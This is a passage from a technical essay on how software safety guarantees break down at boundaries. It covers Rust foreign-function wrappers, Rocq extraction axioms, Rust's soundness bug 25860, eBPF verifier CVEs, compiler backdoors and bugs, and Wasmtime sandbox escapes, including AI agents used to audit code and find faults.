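The agents audited 19 widely used packages, including wrappers for the OpenSSL encryption library and the SQLite database, and found 213 cases of undefined behaviour. A calling program could reach all but 22 of them without any unsafe code of its own. More than half involved memory that the foreign code had freed or reused, or a value, such as a length, that crossed the boundary unchecked. Another 24 came from objects that Rust allowed several threads to use although the foreign library didn't allow it. The audits cost $1,349 in total, excluding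 one package with no recorded cost. A separate audit of the Linux kernel's Rust interfaces found 11 more cases.

There is good evidence that the findings are real. The audits produced 269 findings, including incomplete documentation of unsafe functions and differences from the wrapped library's behaviour. All but nine came with a program that demonstrated the fault, and independent agents reran these programs. In a controlled comparison of two models, an AI judge rated only one of 838 findings false, though no person graded them. The maintainers' response is better evidence because it didn't depend on a model. Of 78 findings reported, they had fixed 24 and rejected none. But most of the faults appear only when a program misuses the library in a particular way, so the total is a poor guide to how many existing programs are vulnerable.

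AI agents can also write the wrappers. Momeu and colleagues used them to wrap about 42% of the public interface of libgit2, a version-control library, and 43% of that of the media library ffmpeg, with one developer checking in between stages. Each project took between 50 and 60 hours and cost a little over $2,000. Their main precaution was to ban ordinary Rust references to any memory that C might also be using, which rules out the kind of fault found in `flate2`. Reviewing agents still found and fixed defects that let Rust code cause undefined behaviour, 8 in the libgit2 wrapper and 13 in the ffmpeg wrapper, and it is not known how many they missed.

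### When one language undoes the other's protection

Foreign code can also weaken defences that work well in each language separately. Attackers often take over a program by corrupting its memory and then making it jump to an address they chose. Rust blocks the first step, so its compiler normally adds no check at the second. C can't reliably block the first step, but many C programs use control-flow integrity, which checks whether a jump's destination is permitted.

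*Cross-Language Attacks* (Mergendahl, Burow and Okhravi, 2022) showed that an attacker can corrupt memory in the C part of a program, where nothing prevents it, and then make the jump in the Rust part, where nothing checks it. Adding Rust to a hardened C program can therefore enable an attack that neither language would allow alone. The paper also found opportunities for such attacks in Firefox, which mixes Rust with C and C++.

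They conclude that a gradual move to safe languages can harm security unless developers take extreme care. Their comparison assumes perfect control-flow integrity in C, which they acknowledge real implementations don't achieve. The attack also needs a memory error in the C part, and every component rewritten in Rust leaves less C code that could contain one. The finding is a stronger argument for checking jumps in the Rust part too than for keeping everything in C.

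### Axioms that stand for outside code

A similar problem arises when a program proved correct in a proof assistant has to run. CompCert's developers wrote most of the compiler in Rocq and proved it correct there. To run it, they use Rocq to translate the code into OCaml. This step, called extraction, removes the proofs and keeps the parts that compute something. The OCaml compiler then combines the extracted code with handwritten OCaml code.

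The proved part sometimes has to call the handwritten part, usually for speed. Rocq can't examine OCaml code, so the programmer writes an axiom stating that a function of a certain type exists, and a second line naming the OCaml code to use for that function. These lines serve the same purpose as Rust's `extern` declaration, and Rocq can't check them against the OCaml code either.

Monniaux and Boulmé show what can go wrong with an example that, slightly adapted, looks like this:

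```coq
Axiom next : unit -> nat.
Extract Constant next => "...".   (* OCaml code goes here *)

Definition same : bool := Nat.eqb (next tt) (next tt).

Lemma same_is_true : same = true.
Proof. unfold same. apply Nat.eqb_refl. Qed.
```

The function `next` takes a dummy input, written `tt`, and returns a natural number. The definition of `same` calls it twice with that input and tests whether the results are equal. In Rocq, as in mathematics, a function always gives the same output for the same input. Both calls therefore stand for the same number, and the proof needs only the fact that every number equals itself, not any information about what `next` does.

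Suppose the OCaml code keeps a counter, adds 1 to it at each call and returns the new value. When the extracted program computes `same`, one call returns 1 and the other returns 2. The result is false, although Rocq has accepted a proof that it is true.

Rocq's kernel is working correctly here. The lemma is true of every function that Rocq's language can express, but the OCaml counter isn't one of them, because its result depends on how often the program has called it.

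The axiom in this example is also logically consistent, meaning that nobody can derive a contradiction from it. An inconsistent axiom is a more drastic mistake. Suppose a programmer wants to declare a constant smaller than 10 but mistypes 10 as 0. The axiom then asserts that there is a natural number smaller than 0, which lets Rocq accept a proof of any statement. Programmers can guard against this by proving that something satisfies the axiom, such as 0 for a number smaller than 10.

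That proof doesn't show that the OCaml code satisfies the axiom. The programmer can still attach the axiom to an OCaml constant equal to 11. Extraction drops the condition "smaller than 10" along with the proofs, so the OCaml compiler accepts 11 as an ordinary number. Every theorem that relies on the limit is still correctly proved, but the running program can reach a case that the proofs ruled out. It may then stop with an error, which Monniaux and Boulmé consider better than output that contradicts a theorem. A list of the axioms behind a theorem would include this one, but it wouldn't show that the OCaml constant violates it.

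CompCert's developers avoid the problem largely by leaving such conditions out of their axioms. The one exception Monniaux and Boulmé found is in a variant of the compiler, where an axiom assumes that OCaml's string equality test works. They found no bug in CompCert that came from these axioms or from extraction, and they suspect that academics give both too much attention. That is reassuring about CompCert, but it reflects its developers' discipline, because Rocq would have accepted careless axioms.

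### Containing foreign code and checking its results

One remedy is to limit the damage that foreign code can do. The traditional way is to run it in a separate process, which can't touch the main program's memory. Gülmez and colleagues used a method with less overhead that keeps the C library in the same process. Some Intel and AMD processors let the operating system label each page of memory with one of 16 keys, and a register in the processor determines which keys the running code may use. Before a call, their tool copies the inputs into an area reserved for the C library and blocks access to the rest of the program's memory. If the C code tries to access memory outside that area, the tool discards the area and reports an error, and the Rust program can continue.

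In one set of measurements, an empty call took 23 nanoseconds without isolation, 177 with memory keys and 8,671 with a separate process. Decoding images with the C library libpng took 2–12% longer with memory keys and 25–75% longer with a separate process. Isolation slows programs most when they make frequent calls that do little work. Memory keys rely on a register that any code in the process can change, so an attacker who controls the C library could remove the restriction. Preventing this requires further measures, such as scanning the program for instructions that write to the register. Isolation also doesn't check whether the returned result is correct.

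Another remedy is to check pointers as they enter safe code. Sanitizers, tools that add memory checks to a program, normally test every access through a pointer, including many that Rust has already shown to be safe. *SafeFFI* (Braunsdorf, Lange and colleagues, 2025) moves most of these checks to the point where a raw pointer becomes an ordinary Rust reference. There, it tests whether the memory is still allocated and is large enough for the type. After that, it relies mostly on Rust's own rules to keep accesses safe, adding checks where a later call might free the memory.

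SafeFFI caught every known vulnerability in the team's collection that the underlying sanitizer caught, and one more. In 21 cases it reported the problem earlier and nearer its cause. It reduced the average slowdown from 3.22 times to 2.51 times, which is still too much for most software in daily use but acceptable for testing. Compiling took 2.64 times as long as without checks. SafeFFI can miss errors in programs with several threads, because one thread can free memory just after another has checked it. It also doesn't check other rules, such as which objects threads may share. The prototype modifies a version of the Rust compiler from 2021, so developers can't simply add it to a current project.

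CompCert uses a third approach for some of its handwritten OCaml code, in which it checks the code's output instead of relying on the code being correct. For example, a compiler must decide which values to keep in the processor's few registers. Finding a good arrangement is hard, but checking that two values needed at the same time don't share a register is much easier. An unproved program can therefore produce an arrangement, and a proved checker can accept or reject it. A bug in the unproved program then leads to a failed compilation or slower code, but not to wrong code.

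Checking each answer doesn't by itself solve the counter problem, because a proof may still assume that the adviser gives the same answer twice. Monniaux and Boulmé describe a stricter method, in which the function's type records that its results may vary from call to call. The proof of `same_is_true` would then fail, as it should. But this method makes proofs harder, and any code that calls such a function needs the same marking. Adopting it in CompCert would mean rewriting a significant part of the compiler. The developers of one CompCert variant use the method in places, but remove the marking with an unsafe step so that the rest of the code doesn't need it. Monniaux and Boulmé think this is unlikely to cause errors, since the compiler would have to repeat a request that takes a lot of computation and then go wrong because the answers differed.

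The adviser approach works only when an answer is easier to check than to find and the call does nothing except return that answer. Checking afterwards can't make a call safe if it deletes a file or sends a message. The adviser must also be unable to change the checker's memory. OCaml's safety rules ensure this in CompCert, but an adviser written in C could overwrite the checker or its verdict, so it would also need to be isolated.

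## What happens when the checker accepts a program that it should reject?

A project that bans unsafe blocks and foreign calls still depends on the checker to apply its own rules correctly. Rust's type checker has had a known soundness bug since 2015, which seems to have done little harm because nearly everyone who writes Rust wants the program to work. By contrast, the Linux kernel's eBPF verifier for years had to check programs from anyone with an account on the machine, and some of its bugs let an ordinary user take over the machine.

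### Two reasonable rules about lifetimes

Rust's developers track the fault in the type checker as issue 25860, which dates from May 28, 2015, two weeks after Rust's first stable version. It concerns lifetimes, the periods for which references stay valid. A reference with the longest lifetime, `'static`, stays valid until the program stops.

A reference can point to another reference. The inner one must last at least as long as the outer one, because otherwise the outer one would point to something that no longer exists. When a function takes a nested reference as input, the compiler therefore lets the function's code rely on this rule. This is reasonable, since every nested reference that a caller can pass in satisfies it.

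The compiler also lets a program give a function a more restrictive type than it needs. A function that can handle short-lived references can also handle permanent ones, so the program may store it under a type that accepts only permanent ones. This is also harmless on its own.

The problem starts with a function that takes a nested reference, which it never reads, and an ordinary reference to some data. The inner layer of the nested reference has the same lifetime as the data. The function returns the reference to the data, but gives it the lifetime of the outer layer. This is safe because the outer layer never outlives the inner one, and shortening a lifetime does no harm.

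Suppose a program selects a version of this function in which the outer layer is permanent and the data is short-lived. Nobody could call that version directly, because it requires a permanent reference to a short-lived one. But the program may store the function under a more restrictive type, whose input is a permanent reference to a permanent reference, which is easy to supply. Only the old input type expressed the condition that the data must outlast the outer layer, so the compiler loses that condition when the type changes, and the function returns a short-lived reference labelled as permanent.

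The program can then free the data and keep using the reference without the borrow checker reporting an error. This can also break type safety, because once the allocator has reused the memory for a value of another type, the old reference reads that value as if it had the old type.

### A joke with a working program behind it

*cve-rs* (2024), a package of about 330 lines, made the fault widely known. It provides functions that cause buffer overflows and crashes from invalid memory accesses, but it contains no unsafe code, so `forbid(unsafe_code)` does not reject it.

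The package has an entry in RustSec, Rust's database of security advisories, titled *cve-rs introduces memory vulnerabilities in safe Rust* (2025). The entry describes it as a joke that nobody should use and classes it as "INFO Unsound", an informational notice rather than an ordinary vulnerability. It lists no patched version, as expected for a bug in the compiler. Such an advisory can warn projects that depend on cve-rs by name, but it doesn't help when somebody copies the idea into their own code.

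RustSec's *Advisories with keyword 'soundness-hole'* lists two similar packages from the same day in May 2025, totally-safe and totally-safe-transmute. In safe Rust, totally-safe-transmute converts a value of any type into any other type by using a special file through which Linux lets a process write to its own memory. This doesn't require a fault in the type checker, so repairing the checker wouldn't prevent it. Rust's developers regard the file as outside the language's guarantee.

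### Why the repair has taken so long

The compiler now rejects the original demonstration from 2015. A later repair closed the hole for ordinary function types, but the hole remains open for "higher-ranked" function types, which must work for every possible lifetime. The Rust Project attributes this to the compiler's failure to track the conditions attached to those types' lifetimes.

The Rust Project's *Project Zero* is a plan to fix every known soundness bug in the type system. According to the plan, such bugs stay open because the quick fix, rejecting every program that resembles the one wrongly accepted, would also break a good deal of valid code. The plan starts with a new trait solver, the part of the compiler that works out which implementation of an operation applies to a given type. *Rust's next-generation trait solver* (Alden, 2026) traces this effort to a separate prototype from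 2015. In 2023 the developers decided to write a new solver inside the compiler instead, partly because the prototype's error messages weren't good enough.

The new solver became the default in Rust's nightly test builds in August 2026. In *Enabling the next-generation trait solver on nightly*, lcnr (2026) calls it the largest single change to the compiler since the first release and says it fixes more than 200 reported issues. Switching it on does not by itself fix issue 25860. lcnr writes that removing the old solver will "enable us to fix the remaining type system unsoundnesses", but those fixes are still to come.

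The stable compiler still did not use the solver for general type checking when Rust Blog's *Announcing Rust 1.100.0* (2026) appeared on November 12. In September, *Monthly updates* (2026) from Hexcat, a company that employs several of the developers, gave version 1.101 as the target. Once the solver is in place, the developers still have to make the compiler record the missing conditions on lifetimes and then check them. *Project Zero* schedules the recording for 2026 and lists the checking only under "Future".

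### Honest authors and hostile ones

The delay is easier to defend if programmers never trigger the bug by accident. According to *Project Zero*, the known soundness bugs are obscure and "have rarely if ever affected production systems". The plan cites no survey to support this, but the claim is plausible for issue 25860. To trigger that bug, a programmer would have to write a function with an input that exists only for its type and then store the function under a different type. The plan also warns that if the bugs stay open, one of them is likely to become the basis of an exploit.

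None of this helps against an author who wants the fault to occur. In the thread *Bug still unresolved since 2015 (cve-rs)* on Rust's user forum, a participant describes the hope of taking source code from an enemy spy agency, compiling it with unsafe code disallowed, and running it without worry, but concludes that "we are not there yet".

Soundness bugs are a valid objection to relying on Rust's type checker to contain untrusted code, but fixing them all wouldn't be enough. Safe Rust can delete files and open network connections through the standard library, and banning unsafe code doesn't remove those abilities. The objection is strongest against systems that rely on the language instead of hardware protection, such as research operating systems that run all their programs in one shared memory. In those systems, a program that the type checker wrongly accepts can reach the memory of every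 other program.

### A checker inside the Linux kernel

eBPF works on the same principle, and it is in everyday use. It is a restricted language for small programs that run inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, where they filter network traffic or record what other programs are doing. A fault in ordinary kernel code can crash the machine or expose all its memory. The kernel therefore has a verifier that examines each eBPF program when somebody loads it. If the program passes, a compiler in the kernel usually turns it into machine code.

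DPDK, a networking toolkit that runs outside the kernel, has its own version of eBPF with a separate verifier. Khalili and Cauli (2026), in *AI-Assisted Formal Verification of the DPDK eBPF Verifier*, list what such a verifier has to rule out:

- access to memory that the program has no permission to use,
- reading data that nothing has initialised,
- loops without a limit.

The ban on unlimited loops makes eBPF a total language.

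Memory access is the difficult part to check because a program may add a number to a pointer, and that number may not be known until the program runs, such as a length read from a network packet. The verifier therefore works out the smallest and largest value that each register, one of the processor's small storage slots, can hold at each instruction.

In an example adapted from Khalili and Cauli, a pointer starts 14 bytes into a buffer, and the program adds a register value between 0 and 63 to it, so the result is between 14 and 77. If the buffer has 78 bytes, numbered 0 to 77, the program may read one byte at the resulting position. If the register could also hold 64, the result could be 78, and the verifier would have to reject the program. The programmer could then add a test that exits when the value is above 63. On the path past the test, the verifier lowers the maximum to 63 and accepts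 the read.

The Linux verifier keeps several descriptions of the values each register may hold. It records signed and unsigned ranges for all 64 bits and for the lower 32, and it tracks which individual bits have known values. It uses each description to narrow the others. If any of these steps makes a range too narrow, the verifier may approve an access outside the buffer.

### Wrong ranges and skipped paths

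CVE-2020-8835 was a mistake in how the verifier calculated the range of a 64-bit value's lower 32 bits. It took the lower halves of the smallest and largest possible values as the limits for the lower half of every value in between. The same mistake in decimal would be to conclude that a number between 1 and 101 must end in 01 because both limits do, when it could be 57. The security researcher Manfred Paul used the fault at a hacking contest in March 2020 to gain full control of a machine from an ordinary account. The kernel's developers removed the faulty step.

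CVE-2021-3490, from the following year, involved the operations AND, OR and XOR, which combine two numbers bit by bit. The verifier has one routine for updating the 32-bit range and another for the 64-bit range. When the lower halves of both inputs were fully known, the 32-bit routine skipped its update, because its programmer expected the 64-bit routine to do it. But the 64-bit routine did so only when both inputs were known completely. When only the lower halves were known, neither routine updated the 32-bit range, so the old range stayed in place after the value had changed. A hostile program could use this bug to read and write kernel memory outside its buffer, and use that access to run any code in the kernel.

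Other faults come from a shortcut in the verifier. Each test in a program can double the number of paths through it, so 30 tests in a row can produce more than a billion. The verifier therefore skips the rest of a path when it reaches a point that it has already checked under conditions at least as broad. If it has approved the rest of a program for values from 0 to 63, it doesn't need to check it again for values from 0 to 10. It also ignores differences in registers whose exact values can't affect safety, which lets it skip many more paths.

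In CVE-2023-2163, the verifier failed to mark some registers as relevant to safety. It therefore skipped a dangerous path that it treated as equivalent to a harmless one. An attacker could use this to access any part of kernel memory, even from inside a container, which is supposed to isolate programs that share one kernel. Google's researchers found the fault with Buzzer, a fuzzer they wrote for eBPF.

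The same shortcut was still causing errors in 2026. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-43009* (2026) describes a failure to track which values matter after certain atomic instructions, which read and change memory in one uninterruptible step. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53081* (2026) describes a mistake in comparing registers that the verifier had recorded as differing by a fixed amount. Either error could make the verifier skip a path that it should have checked. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-72111 kernel* (2026) describes another range error, in which the verifier narrowed a register's range without first clearing the old limits.

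### Proving the arithmetic, and testing the rest

Arithmetic mistakes are a good target for proof because correct behaviour is easy to define. *Verifying the Verifier* (2023), by Vishwanathan, Shachnai and colleagues, checks whether inputs inside the recorded ranges can make an operation produce a result outside the range that the verifier calculates. Their tool, Agni, translates the kernel's C code into logical formulas and passes them to an automatic solver. If the solver finds a mismatch, Agni tries to construct an eBPF program that demonstrates it. The team checked 16 kernel versions, from 4.14 to 5.19, and found new bugs in older versions but proved the range analysis sound in the newest.

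That proof didn't cover the shortcut for skipping paths. CVE-2023-2163 affected kernels from version 5.4 onwards, so version 5.19 contained it even though the kernel's range arithmetic was correct.

Testing can cover the whole verifier, but a wrongly accepted program usually runs without any visible sign of trouble. *Fuzzing the Verifier with a Test Oracle*, a 2025 Linux Plumbers Conference talk, explains that fuzzers therefore struggle to find these errors, though they are good at finding crashes and warnings. The talk builds on state embedding, a method that Hao Sun and Zhendong Su published in 2024 to make the errors visible. The tester runs a program that the verifier has accepted and records the values its registers hold. If a register holds 5 at some point, the tester adds code there that performs a forbidden operation when the register holds 5. A correct verifier must reject the new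 program because the forbidden operation can happen. If the verifier accepts the program, it has wrongly ruled out a value that occurred.

Sun and Su found 15 previously unknown bugs in a month, including two that an attacker could use to gain control of the machine. The method only covers the programs that the tester tries, so it can't show that no bugs remain. The 2025 talk proposed building a similar comparison into the kernel, so that any fuzzer could detect when a running program had reached a state that the verifier had ruled out.

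### Faults found with AI

Khalili and Cauli, who work at Huawei, gave an AI agent three open-source verification tools and DPDK's verifier. The agent read the code, identified the 27 functions that track ranges, and wrote small test programs around them. Two of the tools then searched for inputs that would break a single rule, that the minimum of a range must never exceed its maximum. The agent explained each failure, wrote a fix, and used the tools again to prove that the fix obeyed the rule. Khalili and Cauli got their first results in about three hours and found more than 15 bugs this way. One calculation used data from the wrong register, and others had the wrong formula for AND and OR.

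The rule is much weaker than the one Agni checks. A verifier that recorded every register as exactly 0 would satisfy it but be useless. In Khalili and Cauli's own example, the agent found that the verifier could try to divide the most negative 64-bit number by −1, which overflows, and it wrote a fix for that one case. But DPDK's eBPF has no signed division, so the verifier was calculating the range for an operation that never takes place. The agent's fix would have satisfied the rule while leaving that mistake in the code.

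AI also helped find a serious fault in Linux itself. In *bpf, s390*, Kim (2026) reported on July 23 that the verifier and the kernel's compiler for IBM's s390x mainframe processors could treat the same register differently. In eBPF, a 32-bit operation is supposed to zero the upper half of a 64-bit register. Some 32-bit instructions on s390x leave the upper half unchanged, so the compiler has to add an instruction to clear it, using the verifier's marks to decide where.

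A change that first appeared in test versions of Linux 6.18 removed a step that passed these marks between paths. When the verifier skipped a path, the mark could go missing. The verifier then approved the program as though the upper half were zero, but when the program ran, the upper half still held a number the attacker had chosen. Kim used this to gain full control of a test machine from an account with no special rights. Kim didn't publish the attack and had not yet tested a patch. Agni's arithmetic check wouldn't reveal this fault, because the verifier's calculation is correct for eBPF and the compiled program does something else.

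Kim's report was specific about versions and conditions, and it included an offer to send maintainers a working demonstration. By contrast, the kernel's maintainers concluded that none of the eleven supposed eBPF vulnerabilities in a 2025 report was a security issue. In *Linux kernel*, a post to the mailing list that had carried the report, Solar Designer (2025) came to suspect that a language model had produced much of it. The report gave oddly exact success rates for its attacks, from 52% to 95%, but some of its severity scores didn't match the headings above them. Solar Designer had noticed the mismatched scores at the time and attributed them to carelessness.

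The simplest defence is to stop ordinary users from loading eBPF programs, which doesn't depend on finding the next fault in the verifier. An administrator can do this by changing one setting, which makes Kim's attack fail, and many Linux distributions now ship with the restriction in place. Red Hat rated CVE-2026-53081 as only moderate because its systems reserve eBPF for the administrator, who already controls the machine. However, the restriction gives up one of the attractions of having a verifier, which was that users could run their own code safely in the kernel.

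## Can a compiler or runtime put a flaw into a program whose source is clean?

Any compiled program can behave differently from its source, as in the mainframe fault that Kim reported, and reading the source won't reveal the difference. Somebody may have altered the compiler on purpose, the compiler may have a bug, or a correct optimisation may remove a security measure that the programmer wrote. The runtime can also add flaws.

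### A compiler altered on purpose

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described the best-known attack of this kind in *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984). The attack relies on the fact that the C compiler is itself a C program, so its developers use the existing compiler to build the next one. A compiler can therefore contain information that its source doesn't. For example, `\v` in C stands for a control character whose number is 11. The first compiler to support `\v` needs that number in its source. Later versions can define `\v` as `\v`, because the compiler that builds them already translates it to 11.

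Thompson used the same effect for a backdoor. The altered compiler recognised the source of the Unix login program and compiled it to accept either the user's password or one known to Thompson. Anyone who read the compiler's source would have noticed this, so Thompson added a second routine, which recognised the source of the compiler itself and inserted both routines. After compiling this version once, Thompson could delete both routines from the source. The compiled compiler put them back whenever someone used it to build a new compiler, and the login program kept its backdoor "with no trace in source anywhere".

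In *Trusting Trust*, thaliaarchi reports that Thompson later confirmed carrying out the attack internally. People in another department noticed that the compiler grew by one byte each time it compiled itself. To fix this, they rebuilt it from assembly code, which also removed the backdoor they didn't know was there. In *Ken Thompson*, jpluimers (2016) mentions viruses that later attacked programs through their compilers, including one for Delphi in 2009.

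As Thompson concluded, no amount of checking source code alone protects anyone from untrusted code, but David A. Wheeler later developed a test for altered compilers that uses a second, independent compiler. The tester builds the suspect compiler from its source with the second compiler, then uses the result to build the same source again. If the suspect compiler is unaltered and its output doesn't vary from run to run, the final build should match the suspect compiler's own build of that source, byte for byte. An altered compiler passes only if the second compiler contains the same alteration. In *Defending Against Compiler-Based Backdoors* (2015), Regehr recommends that the people who package operating systems test their main compiler for Thompson's attack.

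### Correct optimisations that remove a protection

A correct compiler only has to preserve the results that the language prescribes for the source program. It may rearrange or delete anything that doesn't affect those results, including some security measures.

A Linux routine for generating random numbers, for example, overwrote a sensitive temporary value with zeros when it finished, so that nobody could find the value in memory later. Nothing read the zeros, so the C compiler GCC could delete the overwriting as wasted work. The kernel's developers switched to a function that compilers weren't supposed to remove, but they have since had to repair it twice, once because of a new optimisation in GCC and once for Clang, another C compiler.

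In other cases the compiler relies on the rules about undefined behaviour. A programmer may check for overflow with a test such as `if (x + 10 < x)`, which is true only if the sum has wrapped around to a negative number. But signed integer overflow is undefined in C, so the compiler may assume that it never happens. On that assumption the test is always false, so the compiler deletes it.

Only the first of these programs is strictly clean. The overflow test relies on behavior that C doesn't define, although the programmer may well not have known that.

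Xu, Lu and colleagues, in *Silent Bugs Matter* (2023), collected cases of both kinds. They selected 1,601 bug reports from the trackers of GCC and LLVM, the project that includes Clang, and 3,226 Linux kernel changes whose descriptions suggested a compiler problem. They spent about 1,500 hours on these 4,827 cases and identified 122 security bugs of 48 types.

| What the compiler did | Bugs | Example |
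|---|---|---|
| Removed security code | 60 | Deleted a test for an invalid pointer |
| Added unsafe instructions | 25 | Used an instruction that crashes on some addresses |
| Left sensitive data where it shouldn't be | 21 | Deleted the overwriting of a secret |
| Changed the order of operations | 10 | Moved a division ahead of the test for zero |
| Changed timing | 5 | Made a comparison stop at the first difference, which can reveal part of a secret |
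| Enabled a processor side channel | 1 | Turned a list of cases into a jump that the processor may take before the range check finishes |

About half of the bugs could crash the program, and a fifth could leak information. Xu, Lu and colleagues call such bugs common, but they studied only cases that somebody had reported or fixed, so their figures don't measure how common the bugs are. At least one was serious. At a hacking contest in 2020, a team exploited the deletion of a pointer check to help escape the Chrome browser's sandbox.

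Compiler developers usually mark these reports "invalid", because the compiler has followed the language's rules. The researchers surveyed 62 people with an average of seven years' experience in C. They found that 90% knew what undefined behaviour was, 48% knew that compilers assume it never happens, and 42% knew that this assumption can create security bugs. It seems unrealistic to rely on programmers to prevent a problem that most of them don't know exists.

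Compiler settings help only partly. With all optimisation switched off, 68% of the cases the team could reproduce in GCC and 80% of those in Clang no longer occurred or came to light, but standard benchmarks took about three times as long to run. More selective settings dealt with 61% of the cases in GCC and 48% in Clang, and slowed the benchmarks by 24% and 8% respectively.

A restricted language protects better against bugs like the one in the overflow test. Safe Rust has no undefined behaviour for the compiler to exploit, and it defines what happens when a number overflows. But Rust doesn't guarantee how long a secret stays in memory or how long a comparison takes, so a correct Rust compiler may also delete the code that overwrites a password.

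### A backdoor that appears with only one compiler

An ordinary bug in an unaltered compiler can be as useful to an attacker as a deliberately altered compiler. Bauer, Cuoq and Regehr demonstrated this in *Deniable Backdoors Using Compiler Bugs* (2015) with sudo, the Unix tool that lets approved users run commands as the administrator. They chose a bug in Clang 3.3 (June 2013) that someone else had found by fuzzing and reported publicly, and made a small change to the source of sudo 1.8.13 so that compiling it would trigger the bug.

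The changed program compiled without warnings under Clang 3.3 and passed all of sudo's tests, but it gave full control of the machine to a user who wasn't on the list. When the team compiled the same source with a later Clang or with GCC, sudo denied that user access.

The demonstration is convincing because the team used a formal verification tool to prove the changed source equivalent to the original. The source therefore contained no backdoor for a reviewer or an analysis tool to find, and a proof that it was correct would have been valid. Testing could reveal the backdoor only if the tester used the affected compiler and tried an account that wasn't on the list.

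The team worked on their own copy of sudo and didn't try to get the change past its maintainers. They hoped a reviewer would reject it as needlessly complicated, but they expected that someone who patiently submitted such changes to many projects would sometimes succeed. The backdoor was easy to notice on an affected machine because it let in every unlisted user instead of waiting for a secret command. It also disappears when people move to a newer compiler.

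Bauer and colleagues doubt that compiler bugs often make software insecure by accident, because compilers translate most code correctly and most code isn't critical to security. Those reasons don't apply to an attacker, who can choose both the bug and the program. An attacker targeting GCC had about 3,200 open reports to choose from in its top three priority classes, although many of them didn't involve wrong output.

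Choosing Rust over C doesn't remove this risk. Rust's standard compiler, like the C compiler Clang, uses LLVM for most of its optimisation and to generate machine code, so a bug in LLVM can affect programs in either language.

### Comparing builds, proving compilers and checking translations

One defence is to compile a program with several compilers and compare how the copies behave as they run. Cadar, Pina and Regehr, in *Multi-Version Execution Defeats a Compiler-Bug-Based Backdoor* (2015), did this for sudo using Varan, a system that monitors the requests each copy makes to the operating system. A correct compiler can arrange calculations in many ways but can hardly change which requests the program makes, so a difference in requests suggests that something is wrong.

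They ran a GCC build and a Clang 3.3 build together, and configured Varan to hold any request to start another program until both copies had reached the same point. When an unlisted user tried to run a command, the Clang build tried to start it while the GCC build tried to print a refusal, so Varan stopped both. The defence doesn't require anyone to know about the bug or which compiler has it.

It works only if the compilers don't share the bug. Running extra copies also takes extra processor time, which is negligible for sudo but not for a busy server. And since Varan compares only requests to the operating system, it wouldn't detect that a compiler had left a password in memory. The idea has a precedent in the Boeing 777, which, according to Cadar and colleagues, runs one avionics program, compiled by three compilers, on three kinds of processor.

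Another defence is a compiler with a correctness proof, such as CompCert. In 2011 Xuejun Yang, Regehr and colleagues tested C compilers with Csmith, a fuzzer that generates random C programs, and found faults in every compiler they tried. The faults they found in CompCert were in unproved parts, and they found none in the proved optimisation stages. Monniaux and Boulmé's later findings from CompCert's development history agree with this.

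CompCert compiles only C, and the code it produces runs slower than code from compilers that optimise more aggressively. In 2015 Regehr thought compiling an operating system kernel with it would be a project in itself. Its proof also covers only a program's results, so the proof would still hold if an optimisation deleted code that overwrites a secret. Researchers have built compilers that preserve specific security properties, such as constant running time, but Xu, Lu and colleagues pointed out that nobody had yet applied these techniques to mainstream languages.

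A third possibility is to leave the compiler as it is and prove, after each compilation, that the output matches the source. This method, called translation validation, would have caught the sudo backdoor when the compiler introduced it. CompCert uses it for individual steps, such as assigning values to registers. For whole programs from an ordinary compiler, Bauer and colleagues still considered it a research problem in 2015. Regehr had sketched a version that compiles each function twice, tries to prove the two results equivalent, and splits the function in half if the proof is too hard. No tool could yet compare machine code well enough, and undefined behaviour complicated the comparison because two correct compilers may treat it differently. The method has worked for small systems such as seL4, an operating-system kernel with a correctness proof. Its developers extended the proof to the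 compiled program, so they no longer have to trust the compiler.

Most projects will have to rely on simpler measures. Regehr advises maintainers to be suspicious of elaborate changes and to consider rewriting them, since a rewritten version may no longer trigger the compiler bug. A reader of his post suggested that whenever developers fix a compiler bug, they should make the new compiler warn about code that would have triggered it. Another reader, from the compiler company IAR Systems, replied that the company sometimes builds special compilers that do this, but that doing it for every bug would be a maintenance nightmare. Regehr guessed that most attacks of this kind, if there are any, will never be discovered.

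### WebAssembly code that leaves its sandbox

The attacker's task is easier when a system compiles code from strangers, because nobody reviews the code. Browsers and servers run such code in a compact program format called WebAssembly. Each WebAssembly program, called a module, may read and write only its own block of memory. Wasmtime, a widely used system for running WebAssembly on servers, turns modules into machine code with its main compiler, Cranelift. Wasmtime's developers wrote it in Rust, but Rust's memory-safety guarantee covers only Wasmtime's own code, so Cranelift can be free of memory errors and still produce machine code that has them.

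In 2023 Cranelift had a fault of this kind on ordinary PC processors. A WebAssembly memory address has at most 33 bits, and Wasmtime keeps a region of empty address space around a module's memory to catch stray accesses. Cranelift sometimes calculated 35-bit addresses instead, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-26489* (2023), which rates the fault 9.9 out of 10. With default settings, a hostile module could read and write memory between about 6 and 34 gigabytes past the start of its own block, according to Launchpad's *CVE 2023-26489*. If Wasmtime had placed another module's data there, the attacker could reach it.

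A second fault, on 64-bit ARM processors, became known in April 2026. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-34971* (2026), the compiled code calculated the same address twice, once for the bounds check and once for the access. A mistake in one of Cranelift's rules for choosing instructions could make the two calculations give different results. The program then checked a permitted address but used a forbidden one, which let a module read and write any memory in the program that ran it. This was possible only when modules had 64-bit memories and a defence against a processor flaw called Spectre was off.

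Cranelift's developers had formally verified its rules for choosing instructions, in work published at peer-reviewed conferences. But version 32 introduced the faulty rule, and nobody had updated the formal model to include that version's changes. When the team updated the model, verification found the same bug. Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) sensibly concludes that every change to these rules should be verified before it enters the code.

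AI tools had found the bug first. Over three weeks, engineers from Mozilla, the University of California San Diego and two companies had language-model agents read Wasmtime's most sensitive code and confirm each suspected fault with a working demonstration. The agents found 11 security faults, all in the first two weeks. A user reported a twelfth, bringing the total to three times the number of advisories the project published in all of 2025.

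Six of the 11 faults were in compilers. Apart from the ARM fault, the most serious was in Winch, a newer compiler that Wasmtime doesn't use by default. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-34987*, it let a module reach memory outside its block, which was demonstrated on ARM but was only a theoretical risk on PC processors. The other Cranelift fault was mild. According to Docker's *CVE-2026-34944*, an instruction read 8 bytes too many on some older PC processors, but the module couldn't see the extra data.

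Neither critical fault affected Cranelift on PC processors, the combination most people use in production and the one the team has examined most closely. Neither compiler had continuous fuzzing on ARM, because the free Google service that Wasmtime relies on doesn't offer ARM machines. The Bytecode Alliance doesn't know whether fuzzing would have found the ARM faults.

### A proved library on an unproved runtime

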